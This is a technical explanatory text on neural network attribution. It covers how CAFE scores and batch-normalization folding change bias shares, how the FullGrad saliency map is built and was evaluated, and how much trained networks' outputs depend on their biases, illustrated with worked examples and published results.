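*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps bias contributions separate from the inputs. Its method, CAFE, gives each input a positive and a negative score, and gives all the biases together one positive and one negative score. The paper contrasts this with bias backpropagation, which mixes input and bias contributions.

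CAFE starts from the difference between the input and a reference, usually zero. On the forward pass it carries two running totals for each neuron, one for the contributions that raise its weighted sum and one for those that lower it. A positive bias joins the first total and a negative bias the second. A negative weight swaps the totals. A backward pass then divides the final totals among the inputs and the biases. For the example network at (2, 1) with a reference of zero, this gives

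| | Positive | Negative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All biases | 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The combined scores add the offset to gradient times input. The extra columns show that x₁ raises the output through h₁ and lowers it through h₂.

CAFE departs from gradient times input when a neuron is off. Its setting c, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit CAFE gives to contributions that cancelled each other. For the neuron ReLU(x − 10), the gradient-times-input score of x jumps from 0 to about 10 when x passes 10. With c = 1, CAFE's scores at x = 9.99 are 9.99 for x and −9.99 for the bias, and at x = 10.01 they are 10.01 and −10. These scores don't jump, and they sum to the output on both sides of 10. But x gets a score of 5 at x = 5, where small changes to x don't affect the output.

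Dejl and colleagues suggest that large bias scores may flag predictions that the biases drive more than the input does. But biases that cancel each other out also get large scores, as in the identity network with bias shares of 100 and −100.

The CAFE experiments used seven tabular datasets and measured infidelity, the error in using the scores to predict how the output changes when the inputs change considerably. On ordinary networks, CAFE with c = 0.5 matched or beat every method of similar speed. On a credit dataset, its infidelity for the smaller input changes was 11.89, against 13.81 for integrated gradients and 14.52 for gradient times input. The margin was smaller on most of the other datasets, and on one CAFE's infidelity was 27.549 against 27.554. On transformers, CAFE beat the fast methods on five of the seven datasets.

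They attribute the gains to inputs that cancel each other inside neurons. They counted such a conflict whenever a neuron was off despite receiving nonzero inputs, which was true of 49% of neurons on average in the ordinary networks. The comparison provides little evidence about the bias scores themselves, because infidelity measures how the output changes as the inputs vary, and the biases stay fixed.

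## Batch normalization: its hidden bias and how folding changes the shares

The methods of the last two sections require a list of a network's biases. In many image classifiers this list is ambiguous because of batch normalization, a layer that rescales each neuron's weighted sum to make training more stable. The layer adds a constant that the network does not store as a bias. We can also merge, or fold, the layer into a neighbouring linear layer (fully connected or convolutional), which changes the list of biases but not the function the network computes.

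### The constant in a normalization layer

At test time, batch normalization turns a neuron's weighted sum z into

y = γ·(z − μ)/s + β

The mean μ and the spread s are running averages that the network stored during training. The parameters γ and β are learned, like weights and biases. (In practice, s is the square root of the variance plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) In a convolutional layer, all positions of a filter share the same four numbers. Multiplying out gives

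y = (γ/s)·z + (β − γμ/s)

so the layer is affine, with a weight of γ/s and a constant of β − γμ/s. This constant is an implicit bias, because it acts as a bias but the network stores only the four numbers that go into it. With γ = 1.5, s = 2, μ = 4 and β = 0.5, the layer computes 0.75z − 2.5.

During training the layer is not affine, because it computes the mean and spread from the current batch. If a batch consists of two examples with weighted sums of 2 and 6, the mean is 4 and the spread is 2, so the normalized values are −1 and 1. They stay the same if the second sum rises to 600. The output for one example depends on the other examples in the batch, so the decompositions in the earlier sections apply only to a network in test mode.

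Network designers often leave out the bias of a convolution that feeds a normalization layer, because it has no effect during training. Raising the bias by 10 raises every weighted sum and the batch mean by 10, and subtracting the mean cancels the change. But the neuron still has a constant at test time, −2.5 in the example, even if the convolution has no bias. A program that collects only stored bias parameters would include β = 0.5 but omit the −3 that comes from the mean, so its bias shares would not add up to the offset.

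Srinivas and Fleuret count the running averages among the implicit biases. They observe that in practical networks the implicit biases are often much larger than the stored ones, and suggest that the implicit ones might be more important.

### Folding into the layer before

If the normalization layer comes directly after a linear layer with weights W and bias b, we can substitute z = Wx + b into the formula for y. The result is a single linear layer with

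W′ = γW/s

b′ = γ(b − μ)/s + β

Take a neuron with z = 2x₁ + 4x₂ + 3, followed by the normalization layer above. Folding gives

y = 1.5x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.25

At (1, 1), the original neuron computes z = 9 and y = 0.75·9 − 2.5 = 4.25, and the folded neuron computes 1.5 + 3 − 0.25 = 4.25.

Engineers fold networks mainly to make them faster. Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *To Fold or Not to Fold*, checked that folding preserves the output of small test networks. The total change over 1,000 outputs was at most about one millionth, which they attribute to rounding.

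Folding therefore cannot change anything that depends only on the function, such as the gradient, the gradient-times-input scores, the total offset or integrated gradients. It can change the bias shares. Suppose that the derivative of the network's output with respect to y is 1. The shares are then the constants in y, and there are at least three ways to list them:

| What counts as a bias | Shares | Signed total | Sum of absolute values |
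|---|---|---|---|
| b, the stored mean and β | 2.25, −3, 0.5 | −0.25 | 5.75 |
| b and the normalization layer's whole constant | 2.25, −2.5 | −0.25 | 4.75 |
| The folded bias | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row has the same signed total, but the sum of absolute values is 23 times as large in the first row as in the last. A method that takes absolute values before adding can therefore give different maps for the same function.

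The first two rows also depend on the value of b, which is arbitrary. If we add 100 to both b and μ, the neuron computes the same function, but the shares change from 2.25 and −3 to 77.25 and −78. Fitting the data doesn't determine b, because b cancels in every batch. Its share therefore depends on its initial value and on whether training shrinks all parameters towards zero, as many training recipes do. The folded bias stays the same when b and μ shift together, which is a good reason to fold a network before reading its bias shares.

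A NeurIPS reviewer asked Srinivas and Fleuret to verify that merging the normalization layers does not change their explanation. The table shows that, for the full-gradient decomposition, merging keeps the total the same but changes the individual shares. In the published paper, they discuss the decomposition's properties for networks without batch normalization and say that this assumption loses no generality. This is true for the exact sum, because a folded network with the same output exists, but the shares then belong to the folded network.

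The effect on their FullGrad map is smaller than the factor of 23 suggests. Their formula takes the absolute value of each filter's map of shares and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1 before adding it to the others. The shares of b, the mean and β at each position are all multiples of the same derivative, so their three maps are identical after rescaling. The filter therefore enters the sum three times if we count the pieces separately and once if we fold them. If every convolution has a normalization layer, folding would reduce the weight of all the bias maps equally, relative to the gradient-times-input map. If only some convolutions have one, folding would also shift weight from some layers to others.

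### Folding into the layer after

Some networks place batch normalization after the activation function, so the next linear layer receives normalized values. For a neuron with inputs aᵢ, weights Wᵢ and bias b, where each input has its own normalization constants, folding gives

Wᵢ′ = Wᵢγᵢ/sᵢ

b′ = b + Σᵢ Wᵢ(βᵢ − γᵢμᵢ/sᵢ)

The new bias combines the implicit biases of all the neuron's inputs. In the unfolded network, each input's constant has its own share. After folding, the constants together have a single share, one layer higher. If we display the shares as pictures, they move from one layer's maps to the next layer's.

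The formula should change the weights only for inputs that went through batch normalization. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) fold a network that answers questions about images. One of its layers receives 180 numbers describing two image positions, their coordinates and the question. Only the 48 from the image went through batch normalization, so the researchers change only the weights for those 48.

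Convolutions with padding cause another difficulty. Padding surrounds an image or activation map with zeros so that a filter can also be applied at the edges. These zeros are added after the normalization, so they lack its constant. Pahde and colleagues illustrate this with a normalization layer that adds 1, followed by a 2 by 2 filter whose weights are all 1. On a 3 by 3 map with a border of zeros, the output has 16 positions. The constant contributes 4 at the four middle positions, but only 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners, where the filter overlaps the padding.

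A standard convolution has one bias per filter, so it cannot store constants that vary with position. A possible solution is to rewrite the convolution as a fully connected layer, as *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) does for normalizations whose constants vary with position. A fully connected layer has a separate bias for each output, so it could also store the constants that padding produces.

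### Folding across a ReLU

DenseNets, a family of image classifiers, need a further step because we cannot directly fold the batch normalization layer at the start of each block into a convolution. The convolution before it passes its output to all the later blocks in the group, which normalize that output with different constants. A ReLU separates the layer from the convolution after it.

Pahde and colleagues solve this by swapping the normalization layer and the ReLU. The ReLU turns on where the normalized value passes zero, which is where z passes

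t = μ − βs/γ

They replace the ReLU with an activation function that has its threshold at t. For positive γ, it outputs z if z is above t, and t otherwise. The normalization layer then follows it and can be folded into the convolution. (For negative γ, the neuron is on when z is below t. The paper prints this condition as z < −t.)

In the example, t = 4 − 0.5·2/1.5 = 3.33. At z = 6, the new activation function outputs 6, which the normalization turns into 0.75·6 − 2.5 = 2. At z = 2, it outputs 3.33, which the normalization turns into 0. Both results are the same as before the swap.

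However, the swap changes the shares of neurons that are off. Suppose that the original convolution multiplies the neuron's value by 1 and that the output's derivative with respect to the result is also 1. In the original network at z = 2, the ReLU is off, so the normalization constant has a share of 0. In the folded network, the convolution adds a bias of −2.5 whether or not the neuron is on. The new activation function outputs 3.33 with a slope of 0, and the convolution multiplies this by 0.75 to get 2.5. The two constants cancel, but they are now separate shares of −2.5 and 2.5, so the sum of the absolute values rises from 0 to 5, whereas folding reduced it in the earlier example. The 2.5 is an implicit bias of the activation function, and a decomposition that leaves it out no longer sums to the output.

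### Which layers can be folded

Standard tools fold a normalization layer only if it is next to a linear layer in a simple chain. Yvinec and colleagues give a condition that covers networks with branches. We follow the connections backward and forward from the normalization layer through operations such as addition, concatenation and pooling, which preserve scaling and shifting. Max pooling does so only if γ is positive, because a negative scale turns the maximum into a minimum. Each path stops when it reaches a linear layer or an activation function. The normalization layer can be folded if, on at least one side, the search finds other layers and every path ends at a linear layer.

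Folding changes the values that other parts of the network receive. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two linear layers, and the sum z goes both to the normalization layer from the example, which computes 0.75z − 2.5, and to a second branch. Folding backward multiplies both linear layers by 0.75 and adds −2.5 to the bias of one of them, so the second branch now receives 0.75z − 2.5 instead of z. If this branch starts with a linear layer with weight V and bias c, changing the weight to V/0.75 and the bias to c + 3.33V undoes the change. If it starts with a ReLU, there are no weights to adjust. The ReLU would turn on at z = 3.33 instead of 0, and the network would compute a different function.

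A normalization layer with an activation function directly on each side cannot be folded either if the activation functions stay as they are. Pahde and colleagues change the activation function, so this limit does not apply to their approach.

Folding also doesn't always give a unique set of shares. In the example with two linear layers, we can add the −2.5 to the bias of either layer, or split it between them, without changing the function.

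Yvinec and colleagues found that, on a small processor, folding by the usual rule cut the running time of ResNet-56, an image classifier with skip connections, by 43%, while their algorithm cut it by 51%. On ResNet-50, both cut it by 6.48%.

### Relevance propagation

Folding matters most for layer-wise relevance propagation. The version that equals gradient times input is unaffected, but most practical versions treat positive and negative contributions differently. A common rule passes relevance only along positive contributions. We can apply it to the example neuron at (1, 1), with the biases as extra inputs and a relevance of 4.25:

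| Network | To x₁ | To x₂ | To the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | 0.94 | 1.89 | 1.42 |
| Folded | 1.42 | 2.83 | 0 |

With separate layers, the normalization constant is negative, so all the relevance goes to z. The inputs contribute 2 and 4 to z and the bias contributes 3, so the bias receives a third of the relevance. In the folded neuron, the only bias is −0.25, which receives nothing because it is negative. The inputs therefore receive all of the relevance instead of two thirds, although the neuron computes the same function.

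Guillemot and colleagues folded networks instead of following the earlier practice of letting relevance skip the normalization layers. They compared the two approaches on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They judged the maps by eye, looking for strong colour on the object and little on the background, and found folding better for convolutional networks. For fully connected networks with batch normalization, the maps highlighted every pixel in the centre of the image, with or without folding. They suggest that this may be because the digits always appear in the same place. The same type of network without batch normalization gave good maps and had similar accuracy (97.8%, against 97.4% and 98.3% for the two normalized versions).

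Pahde and colleagues measured the effect of folding instead of comparing the maps by eye. They use the term "canonization" for rewriting a network in a standard form without changing its function, and folding is their main example. They computed relevance maps for four pretrained classifiers before and after folding, using up to 640 photographs from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The table shows two of their measures for two sets of propagation rules. Faithfulness is the average drop in the class score as they blur the image regions in order of relevance. Localization is the fraction of the relevance that lies inside a box around the object. Higher is better for both. In the convolutional layers, the "ε+" rules follow only positive contributions, while the "α2β1" rules also follow negative ones but give positive ones twice the weight.

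| Network | Faithfulness, ε+ | Localization, ε+ | Faithfulness, α2β1 | Localization, α2β1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 |

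Folding improved localization in seven of the eight cases. Faithfulness improved clearly only for DenseNet-121, and it fell by almost a third for EfficientNet-B0 with the α2β1 rules, which Pahde and colleagues conclude do not suit EfficientNets. The localization results are weaker evidence than they look, because a network may use the background, and a map that shows this would score badly. ImageNet objects also tend to be in the centre, which favours any map that highlights the centre, so Pahde and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pascal VOC, where compositions are more varied. Localization again improved in most cases, and the faithfulness of the α2β1 rules on EfficientNet-B0 fell from 0.18 to 0.11.

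The best propagation rules can also depend on whether the network is folded. Pahde and colleagues searched 2,592 configurations on VGG-13, half of them with folding, and varied how strongly the rules favour positive contributions. When they judged the maps by faithfulness, folding had a large effect on the best setting for the early layers. Comparing two sets of rules may therefore give a different result on the folded network.

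Pahde and colleagues present canonization as a remedy for attribution methods that give different results for networks that compute the same function. It helps when the networks differ only in how they divide an affine step between layers, but not with networks A and B from the section on bias shares, which have no normalization layers to fold.

Software can make folding easy to overlook. Zennit, a relevance-propagation package that Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) present in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, has components called canonizers that temporarily merge each normalization layer into an adjacent linear layer just before the package assigns rules to the layers. The paper's example code does this for a VGG-16 with batch normalization. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, also merge the layers for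 relevance propagation, but note that treating each normalization layer as a separate convolution may distribute relevance differently. Two studies that apply the same rules to the same network may therefore get different maps if only one folds it.

### Gradient times input in normalized networks

Although folding does not affect gradient times input, training with batch normalization may. Rao and colleagues tested this with grids of four photographs from different classes, each of which the network classified with at least 99% confidence on its own. For each class, they measured the fraction of the positive attribution that fell on the correct photograph. An uninformative map would score 25%. Gradient times input scored only slightly higher, because its pixel-level scores are noisy.

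Blurring the maps, which averages the scores of neighbouring pixels, greatly improved the result on a VGG-19 without batch normalization. Blurring brought no systematic improvement on a VGG-19 with batch normalization or on ResNet-18, which also has normalization layers.

Rao and colleagues explain this by the signs of the scores. Batch normalization centres the next layer's inputs around zero, which makes the sign of each input, and therefore of its contribution, more or less random. They argue that the information about whether a feature counts for or against the class moves into the normalization layers' biases, which gradient times input leaves out.

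The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation, since blurring helped integrated gradients on ResNet-18 and integrated gradients move part of the offset back onto the inputs. But the explanation is hard to separate from other effects of batch normalization on training. Folding the normalized VGG-19 would give it the same layers as the ordinary one and leave its gradient-times-input scores unchanged. The difference between the two networks must therefore lie in the weights and biases that training produced.

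## The FullGrad saliency map and how it was tested

An image classifier can have thousands of filters, so its full list of bias shares is hard to read. The FullGrad map of Srinivas and Fleuret combines these shares into a single image. It did well in their 2019 experiments, but because of the steps used to produce it, its values no longer add up exactly to the network's output.

### From bias shares to a picture

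A convolutional filter has one share for each position, so its shares form a grid. Each point in the grid corresponds to an area of the photograph, because the filter computes its weighted sum from a small patch around that position. In deeper layers, the patch covers a larger area of the photograph.

Padding keeps the grids aligned with the photograph, but pooling shrinks them. In VGG-16, they go from 224 by 224 positions in the first layers to 14 by 14 in the last convolutional layers. The FullGrad map brings them all to the same size and adds them up:

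FullGrad map = ψ(gradient times input) + Σₗ Σ_c ψ(bias shares of filter c in layer l)

The function ψ has three steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every number in the grid.
2. Rescale the grid so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Each value a becomes (a − min)/(max − min).
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear upsampling, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values.

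Srinivas and Fleuret say that this lets each filter contribute independently to the importance assigned to each location. In their VGG-16 example, no single layer's map outlined the object satisfactorily, but the sum of the maps did.

### What the map leaves out

Two filters with three positions each are enough to show the effect of the first two steps:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
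| Shares of filter A | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| Filter A after rescaling | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shares of filter B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Filter B after rescaling | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the shares | −3.98 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Sum in the map | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The left position lowers the output but gets the highest value in the map, because the absolute value removes the sign. The middle position gets a higher value than the right one, although its total share is 50 times smaller, because rescaling gives the tiny shares of filter B the same range as those of filter A.

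Rescaling also removes the size of the bias. All the shares of a filter are multiples of the same bias, which cancels when we divide by the range, so biases of 0.001 and 100 produce identical maps if the derivatives are the same. In the formula as printed, the "bias" part of the FullGrad map is therefore a sum of rescaled gradient maps from the hidden layers. The value of a bias matters only through the gates, or if it is exactly zero, in which case the filter has no map.

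The biases of fully connected layers have no position in the image, so the map omits them. VGG-16 has three such layers, including the output layer.

Upsampling also changes the total. Enlarging a 14 by 14 grid to 224 by 224 gives it 256 times as many positions, so the sum of its values is roughly 256 times as large. The pixels of the FullGrad map don't add up to the output, although the original shares add up to it exactly when the fully connected biases are included.

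Srinivas and Fleuret call the map approximate for this reason. Sarpong and Commey write that FullGrad satisfies completeness exactly, but that is true of the full-gradient decomposition, not of the map. Their formula also adds the whole bias contribution to every feature's score. In the four-region example network at (2, 1), this would count the offset of −2.5 twice and give a total of 0 instead of 2.5.

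The sum over filters also favours deep layers. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional filters, and 3,072 of them are in the last six convolutional layers, where the grids are 28 by 28 or 14 by 14. Each filter counts as much as the whole gradient-times-input map. Grabska-Barwińska points out that this makes FullGrad over-emphasise low-resolution explanations.

### The 2019 tests

The most common test of a saliency map removes the pixels the map ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. When Srinivas and Fleuret tried this on VGG-16, several methods did about as well as removing random pixels. They attributed this to replacing the removed pixels with black, because scattered black dots create sharp edges that disrupt the network's output wherever the dots are.

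Srinivas and Fleuret removed the least salient pixels instead. If a map is good, the network should not need these pixels, so a smaller change in the output is better. They used a VGG-16 with batch normalization on the ImageNet validation set, and measured the change in the output for the most confident class as a fraction of its original value. They compared FullGrad with other methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image) and Grad-CAM (which weights the activation maps of a late convolutional layer by their average gradients). FullGrad caused the smallest change. The plot on their poster only covers removing 0.1% to 10% of the pixels, so a map could do well by finding a patch of background, even if it ranked the rest of the image badly.

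Another NeurIPS reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper asked why removing the least salient pixels would not create edges too, and wanted a direct comparison of the two versions. The published paper claims only that its version partly separates the effect of the edges from the effect of losing important pixels. Smooth maps have an advantage because their lowest-ranked pixels tend to form connected patches, which have fewer edges than scattered dots. The FullGrad map consists mostly of enlarged low-resolution grids, so it is likely to be smooth. Smoothness can't fully explain the result, because Grad-CAM maps are smooth too.

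The other test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), removes the most salient pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the map found the pixels that matter, the new classifier should be less accurate. Retraining lets the classifier get used to the missing pixels, so the edges should no longer mislead it. Srinivas and Fleuret ran the test on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with a 9-layer VGG network, and averaged the results over three runs. Of the methods compared, FullGrad lowered the accuracy most.

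Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledged that ROAR is imperfect too. The retrained classifier can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, or from parts of the image that the original network ignored, so ROAR does not directly test an explanation of the original network.

Later work gives more reason for caution about both results. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings based on removing or inserting pixels depend heavily on what replaces the missing pixels, and the 2019 ImageNet test replaced them only with black. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that ROAR and most tests without retraining rank methods differently depending on whether they remove the most or the least relevant pixels first.

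### Signs and the choice of post-processing

A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper found the results striking but worried about the loss of sign and magnitude. The reviewer compared FullGrad to guided backpropagation, an older method that makes attractive pictures but distinguishes poorly between classes. The reviewer wrote that the popularity of guided backpropagation had been harmful in some areas of biology and medicine because the method tends to highlight false positives.

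Keeping the signs does not solve the problem, because the sign of a bias share need not match the effect of the input at the same position. The reviewer's example was

y = 10 − ReLU(b − x)

With b = 5 and x = 3, the output is 8. Raising x raises the output, and x has a score of 3, while the share of b is −5. Adding the two at the same position in a map gives −2, so x appears to count against the output. Adding their absolute values gives 8, which avoids the wrong sign but no longer shows the direction of the effect.

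The reviewer also noted that the map places each share at the centre of the area the neuron responds to, instead of spreading it over the whole area. These areas are large in deep layers, so shares from those layers may show imprecisely which pixels matter.

To find out whether FullGrad distinguishes between classes, the reviewer asked for the digit-flip test from the DeepLIFT paper. Srinivas and Fleuret added it, turning an 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels. They also repeated the removal of the least salient pixels on the same dataset of handwritten digits, MNIST. The table shows the average results:

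| Method | Digit flip (higher is better) | Output change, 50% removed (lower is better) | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad with absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad without absolute values | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

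Both versions of FullGrad in the table skip the rescaling step, so they differ only in whether they take absolute values. On the digit flip, the signed version did best, and the version with absolute values did worse than the plain gradient. This makes sense, because the test requires a method to separate evidence for an 8 from evidence for a 3. However, the signed version's average was only about 1 better than the gradient's, while the standard deviations are about 18.

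When the least salient pixels are removed, the two versions swap order, and integrated gradients beat both. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that MNIST suits integrated gradients because its pixels are either black or white and removed pixels become black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero. Most of a digit image is black, so replacing the lowest-ranked half of the pixels with black changes nothing. Gradient times input, which they did not include, would have the same advantage. FullGrad gives some black pixels a positive value because of the bias shares, so it can rank them above parts of the digit.

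Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that no single post-processing method is consistently best. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, leaving out both the absolute value and the rescaling made the results worse. They advise practitioners to choose the post-processing based on the metrics that matter most for their application, and to define those metrics with experts in the field if necessary. They expect the default version to be sufficient for most computer vision tasks.

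This is reasonable advice for someone who knows whether the sign matters. But it weakens the 2019 results as evidence for the method, because the default post-processing suits the two tests in which FullGrad did best. The reviewer raised the paper's score after seeing the digit-flip results, on the understanding that these choices would be disclosed in the published version.

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice between signed and absolute scores as a confounding factor for attribution methods in general. Yang and colleagues plant a trigger pattern in the training images so that they know which pixels cause the network's prediction. They then test nine methods, including FullGrad, which they group with Grad-CAM because both enlarge low-resolution maps. Signed and absolute scores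 often highlight notably different regions of the same image.

### Are the bias shares doing the work?

In 2020, Grabska-Barwińska tested whether the biases explain FullGrad's success. For each layer of VGG-16, she made one map from the bias shares and one from the activation shares.

She removes pixels until the network changes its classification, then records how much of the image signal is gone. To control for artefacts, she repeats the test with maps that the same method produced for other images. These maps are just as smooth but unrelated to the image being tested, so only the difference between the two results is evidence for the method.

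Without the control, removing the most important pixels first made all the VGG-16 maps look equally good, including FullGrad and the plain gradient. With every map, removing about 4% of the signal changed the classification. When the least important pixels were removed first, the classification changed after 20% to 40% of the signal was gone. After subtracting the control, both orders gave similar rankings of the maps.

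The activation shares gave more accurate maps than the bias shares in every layer of VGG-16, with p-values ranging from below 10⁻⁵ in layer 3 to below 10⁻¹³⁰ in the last layer. These p-values show that the difference is consistent across images, but they don't measure its size. In her gazelle example, the bias map of the last convolutional layer was strongest around the edges of the image, which she considered an artefact.

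She then built a map like FullGrad's from activation shares:

1. Add up the activation shares of all the filters in a layer, with their signs.
2. Take the absolute values and rescale them to between 0 and 1.
3. Enlarge the map and add it to those of the other layers.

On VGG-16, the sum of the top three layers was better than FullGrad, and the sum of all the hidden layers was better still. With this map, she could remove about 15% more of the signal than with the control maps before the classification changed. Adding the gradient-times-input map made the result worse, although it is the only part of her map that belongs to the full-gradient decomposition.

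She concluded that FullGrad works because it combines explanations from the whole network, not because it decomposes the output exactly. Her results with a bias-free ResNet-50 also support this. The activation shares are complete in that network, and the signed maps improved in many layers, but the best maps she could get from it did not.

The comparison does not show how the published FullGrad map would have ranked, because her version adds the bias shares of all the filters in a layer before taking absolute values, whereas the published method processes each filter separately. In her version, positive and negative shares can cancel and filters with large biases count for more, so it may produce quite different maps. The comparison is still a fair test of the bias shares themselves, arguably fairer than one using the published formula, in which the size of the bias cancels out.

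The benefit of combining layers also depends on the network. On ResNet-50, the best map came from the top two layers, and adding more made it slightly worse. Grabska-Barwińska suspects the cause is how ResNet-50 shrinks its grids. The network mostly skips positions instead of pooling them, which leaves high-frequency artefacts in the maps.

### Later comparisons

FullGrad had mixed results with human participants in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021), which used a VGG-16 trained on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. In a task scored by accuracy, Grad-CAM was best at 43.9%, and FullGrad was second to last at 23.7%, just ahead of integrated gradients at 22.2%. But FullGrad had the second-highest average in a rating experiment. Its average rating for consistency was 4.51, with 61% of responses being "strongly agree", compared with 3.22 for Grad-CAM. People may therefore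 find FullGrad maps consistent without getting much useful information from them, which is close to the reviewer's concern about attractive pictures.

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, tested a variant called FullGrad+ on vision transformers, image classifiers that use attention instead of convolutions. FullGrad+ adds the activation shares of every layer to the bias shares. The full-gradient decomposition is no longer exact on these networks, so they also tested each method with a correction to the backward pass that restores it. They hid parts of the image, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the network's accuracy fell. The table shows averages over four datasets for ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer. Higher is better, and a random map scores 26.9:

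| Method | Original | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| GradCAM+ | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |
| AttCAT | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| GenAtt | 53.4 | 55.2 |

Without the correction, FullGrad+ came fourth of 14 methods, behind three that combine gradients with attention weights, as AttCAT and GenAtt do. With the correction, FullGrad+ had the highest average, although two other corrected methods scored slightly higher on ImageNet.

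These results come from the developers of the correction, and they do not isolate the effect of the biases, because FullGrad+ also contains the activation shares that worked well for Grabska-Barwińska. The results partly support her view. Restoring exactness improved gradient times input by only about one point, while FullGrad+, which combines many layers, scored far higher with or without the correction. But the correction improved FullGrad+ by almost 15 points, so exactness may matter more when a method uses the hidden layers.

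In one of the broadest recent comparisons, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers. They included gradient times input, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, but not the original FullGrad map. They found that rankings from convolutional networks do not carry over reliably to transformers. Grad-CAM-type methods did best on most networks when maps were scored against boxes around the objects, but a stricter test with pixel-level outlines showed that much of this lead came from scores near the top of the scale, where the box test could not distinguish good maps from better ones. FullGrad's two wins in 2019 were on VGG networks, so they are weak evidence about how it would rank on newer classifiers.

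## What biases contribute in trained networks

Deleting the biases from a trained ResNet-50 ruins its accuracy, but careful retraining can produce a ResNet-50 without biases that is almost as accurate. Results like these seem to conflict because researchers have measured three different things: how much of a trained network's output comes from the offset, how well the network performs after its biases are deleted, and how well a network can perform if it never has biases.

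At (0, 0.5), the four-region example network outputs 0. Leaving out the offset gives 0.5, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. Deleting the three biases gives 1, because h₁ turns on and h₂ turns off. Training without biases would produce different weights, so its result cannot be predicted from this network.

### How much of the output the offset carries

Wang and colleagues measured this in *Bias Also Matters* by classifying images with one part of the output at a time. At each test image, a trained network has a gradient and an offset for every class. They compared the accuracy of the whole network with its accuracy when only the gradient term, w_x·x, or only the offsets decided the class:

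| Dataset | Whole network | w_x·x only | Offsets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% |

Random guessing would be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which have ten classes each, and 1% accurate on CIFAR-100. The offsets alone are therefore much more accurate than guessing, at least on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

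It may seem odd that a constant can classify images. But the offset is constant only within a linear region, and each class has its own. Take a network with one input and two classes, A and B:

A = ReLU(x + 1)
B = ReLU(1 − x)

The offsets carry information about x because x determines which neurons are on. At x = 2, the output is 3 for A and 0 for B. Only A's neuron is on, so the offsets are 1 for A and 0 for B, and they favour A, as the whole network does. At x = −2, they favour B. Between −1 and 1, both neurons are on and both offsets are 1, so the offsets cannot separate the classes.

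The offsets affect a prediction only through their differences between classes. Adding 100 to the output bias of every class would increase every offset by 100 without changing any prediction, so accuracy is a better measure of what the biases contribute than the size of the offsets.

Offsets can matter even when they classify badly by themselves. On Fashion-MNIST, they get only 24.6% right alone, but leaving them out lowers the network's accuracy by 18.6 points. For example, suppose the gradient terms are 5 for the wrong class and 4 for the correct one, and the offsets are −2 and 0. The gradient terms alone choose the wrong class, but the whole network chooses the correct one, with 4 against 3.

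The gradient term in the table still benefits from the biases, which helped set the gates, so 71.5% is not the accuracy of a network without biases. The split also depends on where zero falls on the pixel scale, so a shift of the kind described earlier would not change the 90.9% but could change the other two figures.

### Deleting the biases of a trained network

Grabska-Barwińska set the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. This destroyed the accuracy of most of the classifiers. The effect depended on batch normalization, and every network that used it was sensitive to the change.

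The neuron from the section on batch normalization shows how this can happen. Its weighted sum z has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the normalization layer turns it into 0.75z − 2.5. If z follows a bell curve, a ReLU after this layer is on for about 63% of inputs. Removing the constant leaves 0.75z, which turns the ReLU on for about 98% of inputs and raises its average input from 0.5 to 3. Whether the neuron is on then barely distinguishes between images, and the layers above receive values far from those in training.

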